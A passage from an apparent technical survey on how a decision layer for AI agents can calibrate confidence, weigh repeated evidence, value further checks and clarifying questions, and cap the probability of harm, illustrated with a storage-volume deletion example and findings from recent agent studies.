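A language model's token probabilities measure how predictable its wording is, given the text so far. If the agent misreads a volume's identifier, its later sentences follow from that mistake, so the model may assign 99% probability to each word of "this volume has no attachments" while describing the wrong volume. Token probabilities also can't reflect facts that never reached the model, such as a service that started using the volume after the last inventory update.

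Researchers compute *semantic entropy* by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the samples spread across the groups. This keeps different wordings of the same answer from counting as disagreement. Lin and colleagues explain why actions are harder to group. Differently worded database queries may return the same result, and identical commands may have different effects if the system has changed in between. To measure agreement among proposed commands, a designer therefore has to define which ones count as equivalent for the task.

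Another method is to show the model its own answer and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reported encouraging results with this method across a range of tasks. It also reported that models trained to predict whether they would know an answer, before proposing one, were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Good calibration on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on questions about storage volumes.

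The main signals compare as follows.

| Signal | What it measures | Access and cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the wording was | Requires the model's probabilities; no extra runs | Mistakes in the earlier text; facts the model never saw |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | Text only; almost free | Systematic overconfidence; effects of the prompt's wording |
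| Agreement among samples | Whether the model gives the same answer again | Text only; ten samples take ten runs | Mistakes that recur in every sample |
| Probes of internal activations | Internal patterns that accompanied correct answers in labelled examples | Requires access to the model's internals; cheap at each step | Differences between the training questions and the agent's actions |
| Review by another model | Faults that the reviewing model finds | One more agent run | Faults that both models overlook |
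| Tool checks | One specific fact about the system | One call per check | Anything outside the check; stale or partial data |

Probes use little enough compute to run at every step, but many agents use closed models that don't expose their activations. Lin and colleagues also found no study in their collection that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions predicts whether an agent's actions are correct in long tasks with tools.

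A designer can combine signals from the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) observes that earlier methods typically judge confidence from the final action alone. Its own method uses the token log-probabilities from every step, which could reveal uncertainty about the volume's identifier in the second step even if the final command has a high probability. The layer still has to learn how such patterns relate to outcomes. Shaikh similarly treats entropy, the spread of the model's token probabilities, as evidence for the posterior rather than as the posterior itself.

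The kind of tool also affects how far an agent's confidence can be trusted. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that access to web search made agents more overconfident, while access to a code interpreter made them less so. It attributes this to search returning noisy material that the agent takes as support, whereas running code gives definite feedback. By analogy, reading an internal wiki page about a volume may make an agent more confident without making it more accurate. Querying the cloud provider for current attachments would be a better check, though it could miss a monthly job that attaches the volume only while it runs.

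### How far agents overestimate their success

The clearest measurements come from programming, where tests can check whether the agent succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that involve about four files on average. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct, without being able to run the tests. In a variant, this agent's instructions were to look for bugs first.

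| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, ordinary review | Overestimate when told to find bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 26 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 40 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 20 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The low AUROCs in the table are a more serious problem for a decision layer than the inflated averages. An observation model can correct for a constant exaggeration, but it can't recover a distinction between good and bad patches that the estimates don't contain. If an agent reports 99% for every patch, for example, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the layer keeps its prior.

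The bug-finding instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for correct and incorrect patches by almost the same amount, so it mostly corrected the average. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for incorrect patches more. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a small, plausible change an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%; the patch failed. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences in AUROC are too uncertain to rank the methods, but the overestimates are large enough to be clear.

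Watching the agent at work didn't reliably solve the problem. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each task. The average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked for an estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they went on. A correctly updated belief should not move on average, so both sets of estimates were updated incorrectly. Because they drifted in opposite directions, a designer cannot use one standard correction for confidence expressed partway through a task.

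In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. Every model continued to overestimate its chances after seeing its own failures, although several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more as a result. The models' choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that the probabilities need more improvement than the decision rule.

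Overconfidence also occurs outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks and found that its stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all of them. The *expected calibration error* ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bands of similar confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

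These gaps depend on how hard the tasks are. An agent that always states 75% confidence overestimates itself by 50 points on tasks it solves a quarter of the time, and underestimates itself on tasks it nearly always solves. The figures also come from models from 2025. Operators should therefore measure the gap for their own model and tasks before relying on the agent's confidence or a published correction.

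### Recalibration on labelled outcomes

Recalibration replaces a stated probability with one that matches the outcomes of past cases. The simplest method is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature, chosen to best fit labelled cases. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 0.99 (99 to 1) becomes about 0.91 (about 10 to 1). Because the method fits only one number, a fairly small labelled set can be enough if it contains a reasonable number of both outcomes.

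Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 0.5, so it could not correct an agent that states 77% and succeeds 22% of the time. *Platt scaling* can, because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the ordinary reviews by GPT-5.2-Codex, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But with an AUROC of 0.58, calibrated probabilities for these patches must stay fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%, so the layer would still have little basis for accepting one patch and rejecting another.

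*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher stated probability should never lead to a lower corrected one. Suppose 100 volumes have a stated probability of 0.80 of being unused, another 100 have 0.90 and another 100 have 0.95, and that 90, 86 and 97 of them, respectively, are unused. The observed rate falls from 0.90 in the first group to 0.86 in the second, so the method merges those groups and assigns 0.88 to both. The third group gets 0.97. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that a single temperature cannot, but it needs more data because it estimates each corrected probability from the cases in its own group.

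Lin and colleagues tried isotonic regression on an agent that answered 300 questions by looking up documents. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and at each step it estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct, which produced 954 estimates. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.59. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions and refitted the regression, the 95% interval for the error ran from 0.017 to 0.133, so 300 questions were not enough to guarantee an improvement.

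The single correction also left large errors at individual steps. The original estimates were about 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. After recalibration, the largest calibration error at any step with enough data was still 0.26, down from 0.29. A layer that uses estimates from different stages of a task should check their calibration at each stage, even though this leaves fewer cases for each check.

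The upper threshold in the storage case is harder to check with data, because the layer may delete without asking only if the estimated chance of a mistake is below about one in 245. If a designer checks the 100 volumes with the highest stated probabilities and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1% or 0.1%. Isotonic regression would assign that group a probability of 1, which the layer would treat as certainty. Whatever the recalibration method, the designer would need about 730 independent cases in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 245.

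A recalibrated probability already includes the base rate, so multiplying its odds by the prior odds counts the base rate twice. In the invented records, the agent's assurance corresponds to a probability of 0.934, or odds of 14.25 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the prior odds of 9 to 1 would wrongly give a probability of 0.992. Papamarkou and colleagues avoid this by dividing the recalibrated probability of each state by its prior probability before using it as evidence. In odds, this gives a likelihood ratio of 14.25/9, or 1.58, and updating the prior with it returns p to 0.934. Double counting can change the decision. If the log is also quiet and independent of the agent's report, the correct posterior is 0.991 and the layer asks, but counting the base rate twice gives 0.999 and the layer deletes.

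Developers can also train the agent to give better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewards the agent for stating confidence at each step that matches whether the whole task succeeds, rather than whether that step looked correct. In tests on recorded runs of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. When the model trained while acting in a simulated household, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 and its success rate did not drop. Unlike recalibration, this kind of training can improve the ranking of cases. An error of 0.1 would still be far too large for a threshold of 0.996. The tests also used small models in text games and a simulated shop.

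### Repeated evidence and tempered updates

After the first quiet reading, p is 0.986. Suppose the agent reads the same log an hour later and finds it still quiet. If the layer treats this reading as independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by 8 again, which gives 576 to 1, or p = 0.998, and deletes the volume without asking.

Adding log-likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once the state is known, and these signals are not. When the log of a volume in use is quiet, there is usually a reason, such as a backup job that runs only once a month, and the same reason will probably keep the log quiet an hour later. If the second reading adds no information, the true probability is still 0.986. The layer then deletes the volume, with an expected utility of 3.15, when asking would have had an expected utility of 7.86.

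Papamarkou and colleagues propose a *tempered update*, which reduces the weight of each piece of evidence by an exponent α:

new belief ∝ old belief × likelihood^α

The layer calculates this for each state and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In log-odds form, it adds α times the log-likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds. An α of 1 gives the ordinary Bayes update, and an α of 0 ignores the evidence.

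| Weight on the second reading | Odds that the volume is unused | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 72 to 1 | 0.986 | Ask the owner |
| α = 0.25 | 121 to 1 | 0.992 | Ask the owner |
| α = 1 | 576 to 1 | 0.998 | Delete |

Their general formula assigns one α to each source, so both readings of the log would have the same weight. Applying 0.25 to both would give only 0.962, because that also discounts the first reading, which is sound evidence. The table gives the first reading full weight and discounts only the second.

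A designer can fit α on held-out tasks by choosing the value whose posterior best matches the outcomes. Suppose the company took a second reading for every volume in its records whose log was quiet the first time. All 720 unused volumes were quiet again, as were six of the ten in use. After two quiet readings, the odds that a volume is unused are therefore 720 to 6, or 120 to 1, which an α of about 0.25 reproduces. The estimate is fragile because it depends on only ten in-use volumes. If two of them had been quiet again instead of six, the fitted α would be about 0.77 and the layer would delete the volume.

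Papamarkou and colleagues also describe a way to update α as outcomes arrive. The layer adds up each source's *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the source gave to what turned out to be true. It then calculates weights that add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−β × total log-loss), where β sets how sharply the weights respond to differences in total log-loss. Each source's α is its weight multiplied by a chosen maximum. With total losses of 10 and 12, β = 0.5 and a maximum of 1, the two sources get α values of about 0.73 and 0.27.

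This scheme gives more weight to accurate sources but doesn't account for whether they repeat each other. Two equally accurate sources would each get a weight of 0.5, which is right if they are copies of one log but discards half the evidence if they are independent. The totals also grow with every call, so a source the layer consults more often loses weight unless the designer compares sources on the same tasks or uses averages. Fitting α to the combined posterior on held-out tasks avoids these problems, but it requires labelled cases where the sources appeared together.

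Even a well-fitted α can fail if the agent keeps repeating the check. With α = 0.25 on every reading after the first, a fourth quiet reading would raise p to 0.997 and trigger deletion, even though the agent has only reread the same log. A better solution, which Papamarkou and colleagues also mention, is to make the observation model depend on what the layer has already observed. For the fourth reading, the model would use the probability, in each state, that a log already quiet three times is quiet again. If that probability is close to 1 in both states, the likelihood ratio is also close to 1 and further readings barely change p. The layer can also record where each signal came from and give no extra weight to one that relies on the same data. For example, if the agent wrote its assurance after reading the log, the assurance partly repeats the log.

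Agreement among different models can also be misleading. Kaddour and colleagues compared the predictions their three models made before attempting each task. In 87% of cases, all three agreed on whether the attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. A layer that treated three confident predictions as independent evidence would have produced its most confident estimates in cases where it was usually wrong.

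Dependence has a different effect when the proposed action has several parts that all have to succeed. Suppose the agent wants to delete two volumes, each with a probability of 0.95 of being unused. Multiplying gives 0.9025 for both, but the correct figure also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two states:

P(both unused) = 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ

If both volumes belong to one project, and are either both in use or both unused, ρ is 1 and the probability is 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities of positively correlated parts gives a result that is too low, whereas repeated evidence makes a posterior too confident. Lin and colleagues found that, in simulated household tasks, multiplying the success rates of individual steps understated how often the agent completed a longer sequence without an error. They advise fitting a probability for the whole run directly when there are enough labelled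 runs.

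## Deciding whether to check further first

After the activity log shows no activity, the odds that the volume is unused are 72 to 1, so p is about 0.986. The best immediate choice is to ask the owner, which has an expected utility of 7.86. The agent could also disconnect the volume for a trial period, watch for failing services and then decide. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how often its result would lead to a better decision, and how much better that decision would be.

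### The value of one check

The *value of information* of a check is the expected utility of deciding after seeing its result, minus the expected utility of the best decision available now. The concept comes from the decision analysis of the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models and write it in this form:

VoI = Σ P(result) × V(posterior after that result) − V(current posterior)

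Here V is the expected utility of the best permitted action under a given posterior. The layer should run a check only if the check's value of information exceeds the utility lost by running it.

Suppose disconnecting a volume as a test makes a service fail visibly for 95% of volumes in use. For 2% of unused volumes, the test gives a false alarm because something unrelated breaks at the same time.

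| Result | Probability | p afterwards | Best choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.967 | 0.9993 | Delete | 9.65 |
| Alarm | 0.033 | 0.60 | Ask the owner | 4.03 |

The weighted average is 9.46, so the trial is worth up to 9.46 − 7.86 = 1.60. In 96.7% of cases the layer no longer needs to ask the owner, which raises the average by 1.93. In about one case in 1,460 the trial misses a volume in use and the layer deletes it, which lowers the average by 0.34.

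When asking the owner is the best immediate choice, no check can be worth more than 2, because asking already gives a perfect answer and lowers utility by only 2. If the owner is away, the best immediate choice at this p is to delete, which has an expected utility of only 3.15, and the same trial is then worth 6.18.

The value also depends on where p starts:

| p before the trial | Best immediate choice | Expected utility now | Expected utility with the trial | Value of the trial |
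|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Ask | 7.00 | 7.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | Ask | 7.50 | 8.14 | 0.64 |
| 0.986 | Ask | 7.86 | 9.46 | 1.60 |
| 0.999 | Delete | 9.50 | 9.92 | 0.42 |

The trial is worth least at p = 0.90, where uncertainty is greatest. Even if no alarm sounds, p rises only to 0.994, which is below the threshold of 0.996, so the layer still has to ask. The trial's value peaks at 1.85 when p is at the threshold, because the choice then depends on the result.

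These figures are correct only if the trial exposes 95% of the in-use volumes that have quiet logs. A volume that serves only a monthly job has a quiet log, and disconnecting it briefly would probably not trigger an alarm either. If the trial exposes less than about 71% of in-use volumes with quiet logs, the layer asks the owner whatever the result, so the trial has no value.

### Checks that cannot change the choice

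Suppose the agent has not yet given its opinion of the volume, and that this opinion is independent of the log once the state is known. With the error rates from the company's records, an assurance that nothing depends on the volume would raise p from 0.986 to 0.991, and a hesitant answer would lower it to 0.90. The layer would ask the owner in both cases, so the average expected utility would stay at 7.86. Consulting the agent therefore adds no expected utility, even though its answer is informative about the volume.

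*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a well-known proof that the value of information is never negative before costs. The layer can always ignore the result and take the action it would have taken anyway. The updated probabilities, averaged over the possible results, equal the current ones, so that action has the same expected utility as before. The information has positive value if some possible result would make another action better, and zero value otherwise.

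The proof assumes that the layer updates correctly and that the check leaves the options and their utilities unchanged. A trial disconnection violates the second assumption because it can interrupt a service, so the designer has to subtract that harm from the trial's expected benefit.

Many systems choose questions by *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty. This measure would give the agent's opinion a positive score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with the value of information on ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model. The assistant reached its best correctness score, 0.55, after an average of 5.6 questions when it used the value of information. When it used information gain, it asked up to nine questions and stayed just below 0.54. The reduction in questions is a clearer result than the slight gain in correctness.

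### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question is a check that mainly takes up the time of the person who answers it. Suppose the layer can ask the engineer who made the request whether the volume is unused, and asking reduces utility by 0.5. If engineers say yes for 99% of unused volumes and 20% of volumes in use, a yes raises p to 0.997 and the layer deletes. The answer is worth 0.62, slightly more than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the layer should ask. If engineers instead say yes for 30% of volumes in use, a yes leaves p slightly below the threshold. The layer then consults the owner whatever the engineer says, so the answer is worth nothing.

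For less structured requests, Dong and colleagues use the language model to estimate the terms in the formula. It assigns probabilities to the possible intentions behind the request, simulates the answers to several candidate questions and estimates how each answer would change those probabilities. They allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, to keep the number of possible answers small. In one test, the agent had to guess an animal, for a reward of 1, or diagnose a disease, for a reward of 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01. The best alternative scored 3.65 by asking a fixed number of questions, with that number chosen after trying several settings.

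With a penalty of 0.20 for asking, the method scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. If computed correctly, the rule should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a similar method for household tasks in which a simulated user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied only 44% of the preferences. In their question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, and the extra reasoning did not consistently improve its answers.

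Agents that choose questions without such a calculation often choose badly. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. They used an optimisation program to work out which of those facts mattered. In a task about blending sweets, the current prices of glucose syrup and maltose both reduce the best possible profit, but only the maltose price changes the best blend, so an agent loses nothing by not asking about the glucose price.

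Three of the four models that Tang and colleagues tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting a plan, they learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. On the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the best plan.

Some questions are unnecessary because the user has already answered them. Of the 609 questions that models asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated and 24% one the user had left out. Encouraging agents to ask more only partly helps. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, even the best agent asked for 44.3% of the information that only the user could provide. Adding a separate clarification phase raised that share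 and the success rate, but also the proportion of unnecessary questions.

A designer also has to estimate how good the answers will be. When Tang and colleagues had people play the operator, 43% of the human operators' replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. A layer tuned on simulated users may therefore overestimate how much information each question will yield.

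### Read-only checks before irreversible steps

Information has value only while the layer can still act on it. Once the agent has deleted the volume, learning that a monthly job relied on it can no longer prevent the loss. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit for information that arrives partway through a task:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

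where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. They tested the idea by withholding a detail from an agent and supplying it at a fixed point in the task. On one set of short tasks, agents who lacked the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it at 30% raised it only to 50%, and at 70% it made no difference. Each figure comes from at most 28 combinations of task and model. In the storage case C jumps from 0 to 1 with a single command, so every check has to come before it.

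A read-only check, such as reading a log or listing the services attached to a volume, leaves the system unchanged and every option available. The trial disconnection is reversible but can still do harm. Suppose it lasts a week and, as in the earlier example of detaching the volume, loses 1 in storage charges if the volume is unused and 30 in disruption if it is in use. Before the agent reads the log, the probability p that the volume is unused is 0.90, so the trial's expected loss is 3.90 and its net gain is only 0.05. If the log shows no traffic, p rises to 0.986, the expected loss falls to about 1.40 and the net gain rises to 0.20. If the log shows traffic, the layer can ask the owner without disconnecting anything. The agent should therefore read the log before trying the disconnection.

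Inspecting its environment first also helps an agent find out what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks and gave the agent a tool for requesting them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing details when it could inspect the data and 11% when it had only the written request.

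When an action is easy to correct, it may be better to act first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer, because a correction gave it the same information as asking and was needed only if the answer was wrong. An agent could therefore rename a draft document without checking first, but not delete a volume that has no backup. Even after thorough checks, the agent should repeat any quick check whose result may have changed, such as listing the attached services, just before it deletes the volume.

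### Several checks in a row

The one-check formula can reject a check that is worthwhile as part of a sequence. At p = 0.90, the layer asks the owner after either a quiet or a busy log, so reading the log appears to be worth nothing. But the log is quiet 73% of the time, and the trial then has a net gain of 0.20. Reading the log is therefore worth about 0.15 if the trial is available afterwards.

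Tang and colleagues also found that how much a fact matters depends on which other facts the agent knows. In a task about scheduling rides for two vehicles, knowing the 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference on its own, but it mattered once the agent knew the other missing facts. Knowing one vehicle's return deadline mattered a great deal when the agent otherwise had only the records, but very little when it knew everything else.

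*Optimal stopping* is the problem of deciding when to stop gathering evidence and commit to a choice. The usual solution works backwards. With no checks left, the layer takes the action with the highest expected utility. With one check left, it compares that utility with the average utility it would obtain after the check, minus the utility lost by checking. The larger value becomes the value of reaching that point, and the layer repeats the comparison for two checks, three checks and so on. This procedure is a *dynamic program*. The classical example of optimal stopping is Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, which keeps sampling until the evidence for one hypothesis over the other leaves a fixed interval.

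### Handing over in the middle of an answer

In a sole-authored preprint from August 2026, Shaikh, an independent researcher, applies optimal stopping to a weaker model that can hand a task to a stronger one before finishing its own answer. The weaker model writes an answer in T steps, for example one per token. After step t, B is the probability that its finished answer would be correct. The penalties are κ (kappa) for each further step, γ (gamma) for handing over, and L for a wrong final answer. The stronger model is right with probability q.

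The simplest rule compares handing over now with letting the weaker model finish:

- Hand over: γ + (1 − q)L
- Finish: (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L

Handing over is cheaper when

γ + (1 − q)L < (T − t)κ + (1 − B)L

Subtracting L from both sides, rearranging and dividing by L gives

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The right-hand side is the one-step threshold. The layer hands over sooner if the stronger model is more reliable, if errors cause larger losses or if handing over is cheaper. At the last step, with a stronger model that is never wrong, the threshold is 1 − γ/L, the same as in the two-way choice between acting and escalating. At earlier steps, the final term raises the threshold because continuing with the weaker model means paying for more tokens.

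Shaikh's simulation uses 40 steps, with κ = 0.002, γ = 0.15, L = 1 and q = 0.90. After the first token the threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828. The weaker model answers only 60% of the queries correctly, so the rule hands over 62% of all queries immediately.

The rule hands over too early because it leaves out the option of generating a little more before deciding. Suppose B is 0.60 after the first token, and ten more tokens would reveal whether the answer will be correct. Handing over now gives a loss of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Waiting adds a loss of 0.02 for the ten tokens, followed by 0.058 for finishing in 60% of cases and 0.25 for handing over in the other 40%. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.058 + 0.40 × 0.25, or about 0.155.

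The dynamic program includes this possibility. If V(t, B) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards, then

V(T, B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, (1 − B)L}

V(t, B) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + average of V(t + 1, next B)} for t < T

The best way to continue is at least as good as finishing without ever handing over, because that is one of the ways to continue. At any step and belief, the one-step rule therefore hands over whenever the optimal policy would, and sometimes when it would not. Shaikh proves that the optimal policy also has a threshold at each step if the signals are independent given whether the answer will be correct. In the simulation, the optimal threshold rises only from 0.02 to 0.08 during the answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the last token, when no more evidence can arrive. Handing over early can still be optimal if tokens are expensive. When Shaikh multiplied κ by ten, the optimal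 policy handed over almost every query it was applied to in the first half of the answer.

The simulation covered 40,000 queries. Costs in the table include computing and handovers, but not errors.

| Policy | Correct | Cost per query | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Stronger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| One-step rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

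A single constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, achieved 95.8% at the same cost as optimal stopping. Most of the improvement over the one-step rule therefore came from waiting for evidence, and very little came from changing the threshold at every step. A designer with enough labelled runs to tune a constant threshold may not need the dynamic program. The advantage of the dynamic program is that a change in prices requires only a new calculation.

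The simulation is built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so it tests whether the policy behaves as derived, not whether real models produce suitable signals. It also assumes that the stronger model is right 90% of the time, however hard the query is. Combined policies can therefore beat the stronger model by giving the weaker model the queries it is sure to get right, and Shaikh advises ignoring that margin.

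Shaikh then tested two open coding models, the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on 257 short Python tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so even perfect handovers could have solved at most 83.3% of the tasks. Shaikh estimated B from running averages of three measures of the smaller model's token probabilities, and handed the task to the larger model as soon as B fell below a fixed threshold.

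With a threshold of 0.5, the pair solved 74.7% of the tasks, and the larger model took over 37% of them, on average 29% of the way through the smaller model's answer. This policy generated 30% fewer tokens to solve about 75% of the tasks than one that let the smaller model finish every answer before choosing which tasks to hand over. The larger model needs more computing per token, but the comparison counts tokens from both models equally, so it understates how much computing a handover takes.

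Shaikh published three predictions before running the test. The results support the predictions that handing over mid-answer beats deciding afterwards at equal cost, and that B separates successes from failures better as the answer grows (AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.76). Shaikh did not test the third prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, on real models. The test also left out the dynamic program, so the evidence for it comes only from simulation. The test used only one pair of models and one set of tasks.

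### Checking without end

An agent that can always run another check may never decide. The simplest cause is that its utility calculation subtracts nothing for checking. The value of information is never negative, so the agent then never has a reason to stop. The calculation should subtract some utility for each check to account for the computing it uses, the attention of anyone involved and the delay to whoever made the request.

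Another cause is treating a repeated check as new evidence. Suppose the agent considers reading the quiet log again. If the layer assumes the two readings are independent, it values the second at 0.91. But the company's records show that a quiet reading is usually followed by another, and a second quiet reading would not change the decision to ask the owner. The second reading is therefore worth only about 0.01. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend abstaining or escalating when confidence rests on such fragile evidence.

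Errors in the estimates also make the layer check too often, because it picks the check with the highest estimated value. Suppose five checks are all worthless and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the five estimates will be about 0.58 on average, so a layer that deducts 0.3 for each check will usually still run one. Estimating the chosen check's value again with fresh samples removes most of this bias.

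A rule that keeps checking until the layer is certain enough can fail in a different way, because the available checks may not be able to make it that certain. In a test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, an assistant that asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level needed 12 questions and corrections per conversation. The version that used the value of information needed two to four and gave better answers.

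A designer can also require the layer to record, before each check, which result would change its decision, and to skip the check if no result would. Dong and colleagues' proposed method also limits the number of questions. When the layer reaches such a limit, it should take the best action under its current posterior, which for this volume is to ask the owner. Running out of checks is not evidence that the volume is unused, so the layer should not lower its threshold for deletion when that happens.

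Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to stop checking. In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron describe a method that automatically labels points in existing reasoning examples by whether the information so far is sufficient, then fine-tunes a model on them. They applied it to simulated medical consultations, but their summary gives no figures for the improvement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model both for asking about details missing from a task and for avoiding irrelevant questions. Its questions improved, it completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work.

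## Putting a cap on the probability of harm

Once the layer has finished checking, the expected-utility rule lets it delete the volume whenever p is above about 0.996. A *harm cap* also requires the probability of harm to stay below a set limit, whatever the expected utility. In the storage case, the harm is deleting a volume in use, so its probability is 1 − p. A cap of 0.1% therefore changes the decision only when p is between about 0.996 and 0.999, where it blocks a deletion that the expected-utility rule would allow.

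| p | Risk of harm | Delete | Ask the owner | Expected-utility rule | With a 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 7.50 | 7.95 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.998 | 0.2% | 9.00 | 7.98 | Delete | Ask |
| 0.9995 | 0.05% | 9.75 | 8.00 | Delete | Delete |

### What a cap costs and what it protects against

At p = 0.998 the cap lowers expected utility by 1.02. A defender of the plain rule will object that capping can never improve the average result if the probabilities and utilities are correct. A cap only removes options, so the best remaining option cannot be better than the best on the full list.

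A cap can also cause new information to lower expected utility. Suppose the owner is away, the cap is 0.5% and p is 0.998. The risk of harm is then 0.2%, so the layer may delete the volume, with an expected utility of 9.0. A free check would lower the risk to 0.05% in 80% of cases and raise it to 0.8% in the other 20%. Without a cap, the check would not change the expected utility, because deletion still has an expected utility of 6.0 at a risk of 0.8% and the layer would delete either way. With the cap, the layer has to abstain after the bad result, so running the check lowers the expected utility from 9.0 to 0.8 × 9.75 = 7.8.

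In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) published an example of this kind, in which even perfect information had a negative value. It used chance-constrained programming, a planning method that limits the probability of breaking a constraint. Charnes and Cooper (1975), who had introduced the method, disputed that there was a dilemma, but Morris and Thompson (1981) called the method "seriously deficient" for modelling decisions. A later attempt to remove the anomaly replaced the cap with a utility function, but *Response to "Use of Sample Information"* (1987) points out that this changes the problem and so does not refute Blau. A designer can limit this effect by making the important checks compulsory, so that the layer cannot skip those that might return unfavourable results.

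The case for a cap is that the figures are never exactly right. If the designer enters a loss of 490 and the true loss is 4,900, a 0.1% cap reduces the maximum loss from the mistake from 18 per volume to 2.9. If 490 was right, the cap adds a loss of at most 1.51 per volume while the owner is available and at most 9.5 when nobody can answer.

A Bayesian can correctly reply that uncertainty about the loss belongs in the average. A designer who sees a 12% chance that the loss is 4,900 should enter about 1,020, and an agent following the plain rule then asks at p = 0.998 without any cap. This limits the argument for caps to errors that nobody has quantified. If someone mistyped the saving as 10,000 instead of 10, and the agent had nobody to ask, it would delete any volume with p above about 0.05 under the plain rule. A cap would still block every deletion whose probability of harm exceeded it,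 because it doesn't use the utilities.

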